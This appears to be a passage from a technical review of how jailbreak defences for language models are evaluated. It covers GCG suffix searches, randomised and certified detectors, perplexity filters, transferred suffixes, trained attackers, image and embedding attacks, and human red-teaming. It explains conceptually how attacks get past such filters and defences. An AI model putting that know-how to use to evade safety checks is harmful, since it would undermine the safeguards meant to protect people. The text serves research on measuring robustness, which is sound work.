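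The suffixes GCG finds are fragile in this way, but other working suffixes may not be. If each of a suffix's 20 tokens has a 90% chance of surviving the random changes, a suffix that works only when all its tokens are intact will work in about 12% of copies (0.9²⁰), and would almost never work in a majority of ten copies. A suffix that still works with up to five damaged tokens will work in about 99% of copies. Ordinary GCG does not favour the sturdier suffix because it optimises one exact text.

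An adaptive attack can optimise through the random changes, but the changes make its progress hard to measure. Suppose a good swap lowers the average loss by 0.05, while the random changes give individual measurements a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker measures the old and new suffixes separately, telling them apart at two standard deviations takes about 800 randomly changed copies of each. GCG compares 512 candidates per step, so the compute it needs per step could rise several hundredfold. With fewer copies, it would often keep a candidate that scored well by chance. The search can therefore fail even if all the adversarial suffixes still exist.

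Chen and colleagues also doubt that adding randomness to a safety detector makes it over 60% robust, because twenty tokens are enough to reframe a harmful request so that the detector classifies it as harmless. This argument applies more directly to detectors than to complete systems, because reframing the request may also stop the model from giving the harmful answer.

Work on image defences supports their view, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a randomised image defence by averaging over its random draws. No one has yet done the equivalent for the defences in the table, and the proofs for such defences cover far fewer than 20 changed tokens on average. The 62% to 88% is therefore probably a result of the defences obstructing the search, but the study did not find the jailbreaks that the search would have missed, and randomisation may also have stopped some jailbreaks from working.

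SmoothLLM took its basic idea from randomised smoothing, an image defence with a proof of robustness. *SmoothLLM* (2023) points out that the two defences address different threats and use different random changes. The proof for images therefore does not carry over to a chatbot's answers.

### Whether an expensive search is itself protection

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence that only obstructs the search may still be worth having. They say it makes sense to limit the size of an attacker's changes to images, but nobody checks a chatbot's input for subtle edits, so an attacker is limited mainly by how many model evaluations they can run. A defence is therefore useful if it greatly raises the number of evaluations an attack needs. Jain and colleagues regard robustness against white-box attackers as an aspiration, and think it more realistic to assume that companies keep parts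 of a system secret.

Their experiments seemed to support this. A perplexity filter caught essentially every GCG prompt. When they added low perplexity to the search's objective, GCG often failed to meet both goals. At the highest perplexity weight that left the attack any effect, only 20% of prompts passed a version of the filter that checks short stretches of text. The filter also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. They warned that text optimisers might improve quickly, though this was uncertain.

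A better search method defeated a perplexity filter without a larger budget. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 99.3% of requests behind such a filter with at most 256,000 evaluations, about as many per model as Jain's group had allowed. The comparison is rough, because they used another model and their filter may have been easier to evade. But it suggests that the filter seemed strong in 2023 largely because the search was weak.

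Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence cryptographically secure if a GPU cluster could break it in a day. A standard GCG run on a model of ordinary size takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A thousand A100 GPUs at full speed can do about 2.6 × 10²² operations in a day, enough for some 86,000 such runs. Trying every 128-bit encryption key takes about 3 × 10³⁸ trials, which is 10²¹ times the number of operations in one GCG run.

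These defences add much less work to an attack. Training against GCG's suffixes raised the number of steps on the Llama model less than fivefold, although longer suffixes also make each step take more computation. Even with the several-hundredfold increase in the example of a randomised defence, the search would fit easily into a day on such a cluster. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful search on Gemini took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, and on GPT-5 Mini it took 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the total number of queries, but this many queries would not deter a determined attacker.

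Cryptographers also mostly infer how hard a cipher is to break from failed attempts, but their inference is stronger because many experts have worked on exactly stated problems for decades. The estimated difficulty of breaking a new jailbreak defence often comes from one or two search methods that the defenders ran themselves, so it reflects the strength of those methods and can fall as soon as someone finds a better one.

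Attackers can also do most of the search in advance on a similar model. Yang and colleagues used a model defended with SecAlign to find a single suffix that would work across many prompts, then tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with a newer version of the defence. The suffix succeeded in 63.9% of cases with no further search, and in 78.3% after five more steps of GCG. An ordinary GCG suffix succeeded in none, even after 5,000 steps. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to this Llama-based target, so an attacker needs a fairly similar model for the initial search.

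Trained attackers may further reduce the resources needed. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that needs only the target's answers and a judge. They report that it works on new requests and unseen models without further training, and that it did considerably better than earlier attacks against a Circuit Breakers model with an added detector, without being adapted to that defence. The AI agents in *Claudini* also wrote better searches with moderate resources.

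Defences that make attacks harder do help against people who would give up after a few tries. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and Jain and colleagues suggest using a filter to identify suspicious users instead of rejecting their prompts. How long that protection lasts depends partly on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can add a newly published suffix to its filters or training, but Yang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to deploy a fix everywhere for open models, which others have already copied and modified.

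## What gives stronger evidence than a failed search

An attacker who has a model's parameters can optimise the input embeddings directly instead of searching over tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD can follow the gradient in small steps, as it does on images. If a strong attack of this kind fails, that is better evidence that no text jailbreak exists than a failed GCG run.

### A bound from continuous inputs

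As with mixtures of tokens, the embeddings open to an attacker include those of every text of the same length, so

lowest loss over embeddings ≤ lowest loss over texts ≤ loss of the text that a search found.

If the lowest loss over all embedding sequences of a given length is high, no text of that length has a low loss, regardless of how good the token search is. A low minimum doesn't show whether any text has a low loss. Suppose the input has one position, each embedding is a single number, and the vocabulary has four tokens, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the loss is 5 at each of these points and 0.1 at 1.5, an embedding attack can succeed but no text can.

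A failed embedding attack also needs checking, because it may not have found the lowest loss. The Circuit Breakers defence seemed to withstand such an attack until other researchers changed the optimiser and starting point, after which the attack succeeded on every request.

Kaur's formula for an attack that can "succeed" against a safe model gives the strength of the evidence from each outcome. Suppose an embedding attack succeeds 99% of the time when a text jailbreak exists, and 90% of the time when none does, because continuous attacks break most models anyway. A failure then multiplies the odds of robustness by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 and raises a 50% belief in robustness to 91%. A success multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.99 and lowers the belief only to 48%. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, evaluators will rarely see the attack fail, which is the informative outcome.

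### What image attacks add

Vision-language models give attackers a continuous input that they can actually send. These models turn an image into a sequence of embeddings and feed them to the language model along with the text. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked four of them: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started with an image of random pixels and ran up to 500 steps of PGD to make the model begin its answer with a toxic phrase, with practically no limit on how much the image could change. The attack succeeded every time on all four. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model, and the better of the two token searches had succeeded on Vicuna only 8% of the time.

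The inequality shows why the image attacks could not prove the conjecture that a better search would find text with the same effect. The images proved that harmful embeddings existed, but they did not show how low the loss could go with text. GCG soon confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna. That does not make it any safer to infer from successful image attacks that text attacks exist for the next model.

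There are far more possible images than texts of the same length in tokens. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculate that an image that fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4 can have about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ sets of pixel values. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks optimised in a continuous space still work after the input is converted to tokens. They attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list. This conversion has no useful gradient, so they trained a small network as a differentiable approximation of it and optimised images through that network. With one version of the network, which produced embeddings directly,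 the attack succeeded on 70% of 80 harmful requests, but the success rate was 0% when the same images went through the model's real conversion. With a second version, which produced a weighting over the possible tokens, the success rate fell less, from 71.3% to 47.5%.

A failed image attack is weaker evidence than a failed embedding attack. An image encoder can produce only some of the points in embedding space, which may not include those for ordinary words, so the lowest loss over images may be higher than the lowest loss over texts. This apparently happened when Rando and colleagues protected Chameleon with Circuit Breakers. Their image attacks succeeded on 0% and 3.8% of requests, even with the smooth network still in place, while GCG's text suffixes succeeded on 10%. The difference is only a few requests, but an evaluator who tried only images could have missed the text suffixes.

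The success of continuous attacks also depends on the target string. The embedding version succeeded on 18.8% of requests when the whole target was "Sure" and on 70% when the target was a longer opening that restated the request.

The main advantage of continuous attacks is that they need less computation. Qi's group gave an image attack and a token search the same loss and number of steps, and the token search took about 12 times as much computation. Rando's group estimates that GCG takes about three times as much on Chameleon. Evaluators can use the saved computation for the restarts and longer runs they need before they can treat a failure as a bound. Schwinn and colleagues regard attacks on a model's internal representations as mostly a development tool, because outsiders cannot run them on a hosted chatbot. But a developer who wants to claim robustness can run them, because the developer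 has the model's parameters.

### How a certificate works

A certificate avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing to certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to classify a request as harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the detector works as follows:

1. Replace each token of the request with a blank, independently, with probability β.
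2. Ask the detector whether the result is harmful, and score 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Repeat many times and average the scores.
4. Block the request if the average is at least some threshold τ.

Now let an attacker replace k tokens. With probability βᵏ, the blanks happen to cover all k of those positions, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the other cases, assume the worst, that the detector always answers "harmless". If the average was p before the attack, the average afterwards is at least

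p − (1 − βᵏ).

The proof needs no knowledge of how the detector works or how the attacker searches. For a request that the detector always recognises (p = 1), the guaranteed average is simply βᵏ:

| Tokens replaced | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.00006 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.000015 |

Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so this version can certify at most four replaced tokens when β is 0.1 and seven when it is 0.25. They also certified a version that uses random tokens instead of blanks. Its arithmetic is more complicated, but with a realistic vocabulary the results are nearly the same.

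With random tokens and β = 0.1, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified limit of 2.02 tokens on fifty harmful requests. On average, therefore, an attacker who may replace any two tokens cannot get a request past it. A detector built on Llama-3-8B, with β = 0.25 and a different arrangement, averaged 6.41 tokens.

### What the certified figures assume

The detector blocks a request if about 46 of a million random versions look harmful, and a threshold this low may also block many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary prompts from a public benchmark, and they caution that this does not independently estimate how often the detector would be wrong on other prompts. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average certified limit fell to zero in every configuration they tried. This is because, as the table shows, replacing a single token at β =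 0.1 can already bring the guaranteed average down to 0.1.

The figures also require a million runs of the detector per request. With 10,000 runs, the average limit for blanks falls from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens in one set of experiments. Each certificate individually holds with 99% confidence, so the chance that at least one of fifty is wrong could be as high as about 40%.

The 6.41 comes from a setup that is less like GCG's suffixes than it seems. The detector leaves the first ten tokens of the request alone, adds twenty copies of a padding string at the end, and randomises everything after the tenth token. The certificate counts replacements within that region. It does not cover an attacker who appends six tokens, and it is far from covering a 20-token suffix.

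A higher β gives a larger certified limit but makes the detector less useful. The average limit is 11.47 at β = 0.5 and infinite at β = 1, where the detector's input is only the ten fixed tokens, so later text can't affect it. Chen and colleagues call this infinite limit misleading, because a short addition can change what a request means.

These certificates cannot usefully cover free rewriting for a more basic reason, which is that the number of changed tokens poorly measures change in meaning. A harmless request may be three tokens away from a harmful one, while a paraphrase with the same harmful meaning is twenty away. Someone who paraphrases a request may replace nearly every token, and with twenty replaced tokens and β = 0.25 the guaranteed average is below one in a trillion. Better proofs would not help much on short requests. Chen and colleagues labelled by hand how many tokens would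 have to change before each request stopped being harmful. By their labels, a certificate could cover at most 2.12 changed tokens on average before it also covered harmless requests. The GPT-4o detector's 2.02 is already close to that limit.

The certificate also covers only the detector's decision, and the model might still refuse a request that the detector lets through. One could instead certify that the model never begins a response with "Sure", but an attacker could aim for another opening.

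Attacks give an upper bound on robustness and certificates give a lower bound, so together they estimate it well when the bounds are close. For the verifiable MNIST classifier that AutoAttack tested, the bounds were 0.64 percentage points apart. For Llama-3-8B with random token replacement, measured robustness was 82% under Chen and colleagues' attack with 20-token suffixes, but no certificate covers suffixes that long. The attack and the certificates also concern different systems, since the attack targeted the model's answers. True robustness could be almost anywhere between 0% and 82%.

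### People who look for jailbreaks

People can try the paraphrases and changes of framing that certificates leave out. Schwinn and colleagues, citing work from 2024, wrote that human jailbreakers still did better than automatic attacks. People had found simple rewordings, such as a change of tense or a more polite tone, that got past most leading models of the time. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, people solved every case that the automated search had missed.

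A failed human effort can limit the plausible rate at which people find jailbreaks. If testers find them at a steady rate per hour and T hours produce none, that rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for repeated tries. Three thousand hours without a success would therefore mean at most one jailbreak per thousand hours. This might be reassuring for a small internal tool. For a chatbot whose users spend 100,000 hours trying to break it, the same limit allows up to a hundred successes, and one published success may be enough for everybody else. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detectors that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, reports "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its subtitle. This is the right kind of information, but how reassuring it is depends on how many hours real attackers will spend.

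The steady rate is a generous assumption. More hours from beginners don't replace an expert's insight, and people who share ideas or start from the same list of known tricks tend to fail on the same cases. Skill varied widely even among the contestants who tried every case. A report of human testing therefore has to describe the testers as well as the hours they spent.

An unclaimed bounty gives some evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. The people who knew of the bounty and had the skill probably expected finding a jailbreak to take more effort than the prize was worth, or had a better use for the jailbreak. The bounty's terms also matter, because many testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on any harmful request. Even if they fail to find one, there could still be a separate method that works for each request.

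Independent researchers can't always test the models people most want to know about. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues published their trained attacker in June 2026 in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*. A revised version, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), reports that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming access. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper commercial model. A hosted model may therefore have no published jailbreak because few people were allowed to test it.

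### A trained attacker as a standard test

Limbach's group want an attack on language models that, like AutoAttack for image classifiers, anyone can run on any defence without redesigning it. Their attacker is a language model that writes short prompts for a harmful request. A judge scores the target model's answers, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

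They gave each attack up to 512 answers per request. The table shows success rates on the 60 requests used for training, for two ordinary models and three defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The last two defences train a model to withstand changes to its internal activations and to its embeddings.

| Target | GCG | Best of the other earlier attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
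| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

The new attack is no better than the best older one on the ordinary models, but it is much better on the defended models, where GCG's detection power was at most 0%, 18% and 4%. The new attack did about as well on 40 requests that the attacker had not trained on.

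An attack can outperform its rivals and still fail on many breakable requests. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers. Those tests used different requests, judges and settings, but if all 60 requests here were also breakable, the trained attacker's detection power was 62%. A failure would then raise a 50% belief in robustness to about 72%.

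A trained attacker may also do worst on the most robust models. It learns from prompts that partly work, and a model that refuses everything gives it nothing to learn from. On GLM-5.3-Flash, an attacker trained on that model succeeded on 85% of requests, while one trained on the less robust Qwen-2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. The researchers suspect that the Qwen attacker saw more successes early in its training. They also report that attackers transfer poorly between models that differ a lot in robustness, so someone who downloads a trained attacker and gets no successes on a very robust model has learned little about how well that model resists attacks.

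The judge is another source of doubt. Limbach and colleagues compared automated judges' verdicts with a person's and found that the judges could overstate success rates by up to 213%, which would turn a true 19% into a reported 60%. The new attack still beat the strongest earlier one after they corrected for this. One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes on different answers to the same request are independent, so if it makes the same mistake on every answer to a request, the corrected rate is still too high.

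Nasr's attacks were stronger, but Limbach and colleagues object that they need manual adaptation, enormous amounts of compute and access to proprietary models. These requirements make the attacks a poor standard test, even if they are good evidence about the twelve defences.

### Leaderboards and simpler goals

Ben-Tov and Sharif have turned their comparison of 14 searches into public leaderboards, and anyone can submit a new search, target, loss or template. The leaderboards leave out trained attackers and attacks led by language models. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe their benchmark as a first step towards a standard. The benchmark uses only 15 harmful requests, so a researcher or an AI agent could climb the ranking by tuning a search to them, without finding more jailbreaks for other requests.

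Schwinn and colleagues proposed in February 2025 to make the problem easier to measure. Researchers would study one kind of harm at a time, such as getting a model to use a slur, which a program can check without a judge. They would also compare searches by how much each one raises the probability of a fixed text. The most useful idea here is to train a model to withhold a piece of information unless it receives one particular input, a hidden key, and then see whether an attack gets the information out. As in other known-answer tests, the experimenters know that a solution exists. Companies could publish models of this kind that use their real defences, which outsiders can't reproduce.

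The four conditions that earned PGD its standing as a reference attack are a fair test for these proposals.

| Condition | Trained attacker | Search leaderboards | Hidden key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs end alike | Not established; the main comparison gives one rate per target | Partly testable, with three seeds per request | Testable |
| Extra compute helps less and less | Success levels off after about 100 answers, though more training may still help | The ranking is stable, but losses may still be falling | Testable |
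| Close to exact answers | No | No | A solution is known, though perhaps not the easiest one |
| One stated threat model | Same requests and number of answers, but any text allowed | Yes | Yes |

The hidden key does best because it tests attacks rather than being one. It can show that an attack is weak, but someone has to build a strong one. An attack might find the key and still miss jailbreaks that exploit the meaning of a request.

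Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the objection that results on simplified tasks may not carry over to deployed systems. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when researchers changed colours or simulated bad weather, and a deployed chatbot has filters and monitoring that a simplified task leaves out. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest that models may improve so fast that results on simple tasks soon become obsolete. Their case for simplified tasks is strongest for comparing searches, where a clear answer matters more than realism. They accept that researchers must also study the real problem to decide whether to trust a deployed system.

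They doubted that outside groups would retest language model defences on the scale seen for image classifiers, because the attacks take so much effort and compute. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues published results on twelve defences eight months later. But Nasr's team had resources that most university groups lack, so the prediction may still hold for everyone else.

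### What a report of a failed attack should state

A reader who wants to know how far a failure should change their mind needs the following:

- **The system.** The exact model version and date, its filters, prompt template and tokenisation, and whether the attack optimised against all of these. Schwinn and colleagues note that some commercial models stopped giving way to GCG suffixes after an update, and outsiders could not tell whether the model had become more robust or the company had added a filter.
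- **The limits on the attacker.** What the attacker could change and see, how much text they could add, and how much compute and how many tries they had for each request.
- **The goal.** The target string or judge that guided the search, the judge that scored the answers, and the rates at which it missed real successes and counted false ones.
- **The results for each request.** Which requests resisted every run, how many seeds there were, and whether the loss was still falling at the end. A single average hides all of this.
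- **The attack's record.** How often the same code succeeded on the undefended model, on problems with a known solution and, if possible, on such problems built into the defended system.
- **The adaptation.** What the evaluators changed to suit the defence, and how long they spent on it.
- **The people.** For human testing, the number of testers, their experience and hours, what access and prizes they had, and what counted as a success.

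Suppose a developer reports that 500 steps of GCG with five seeds broke none of 100 requests. On its own, this is very weak evidence that the model is robust. Now suppose the developer also reports that the same attack broke 90 of the requests on the undefended model and found 60 of 100 prompts planted in the defended one. If real jailbreaks are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the attack's detection power is 0.6, and someone who was 50% confident that the model is robust on a given request should be 71% confident after the attack fails. A reader who thinks real jailbreaks are harder to find can redo the calculation with a lower detection power.
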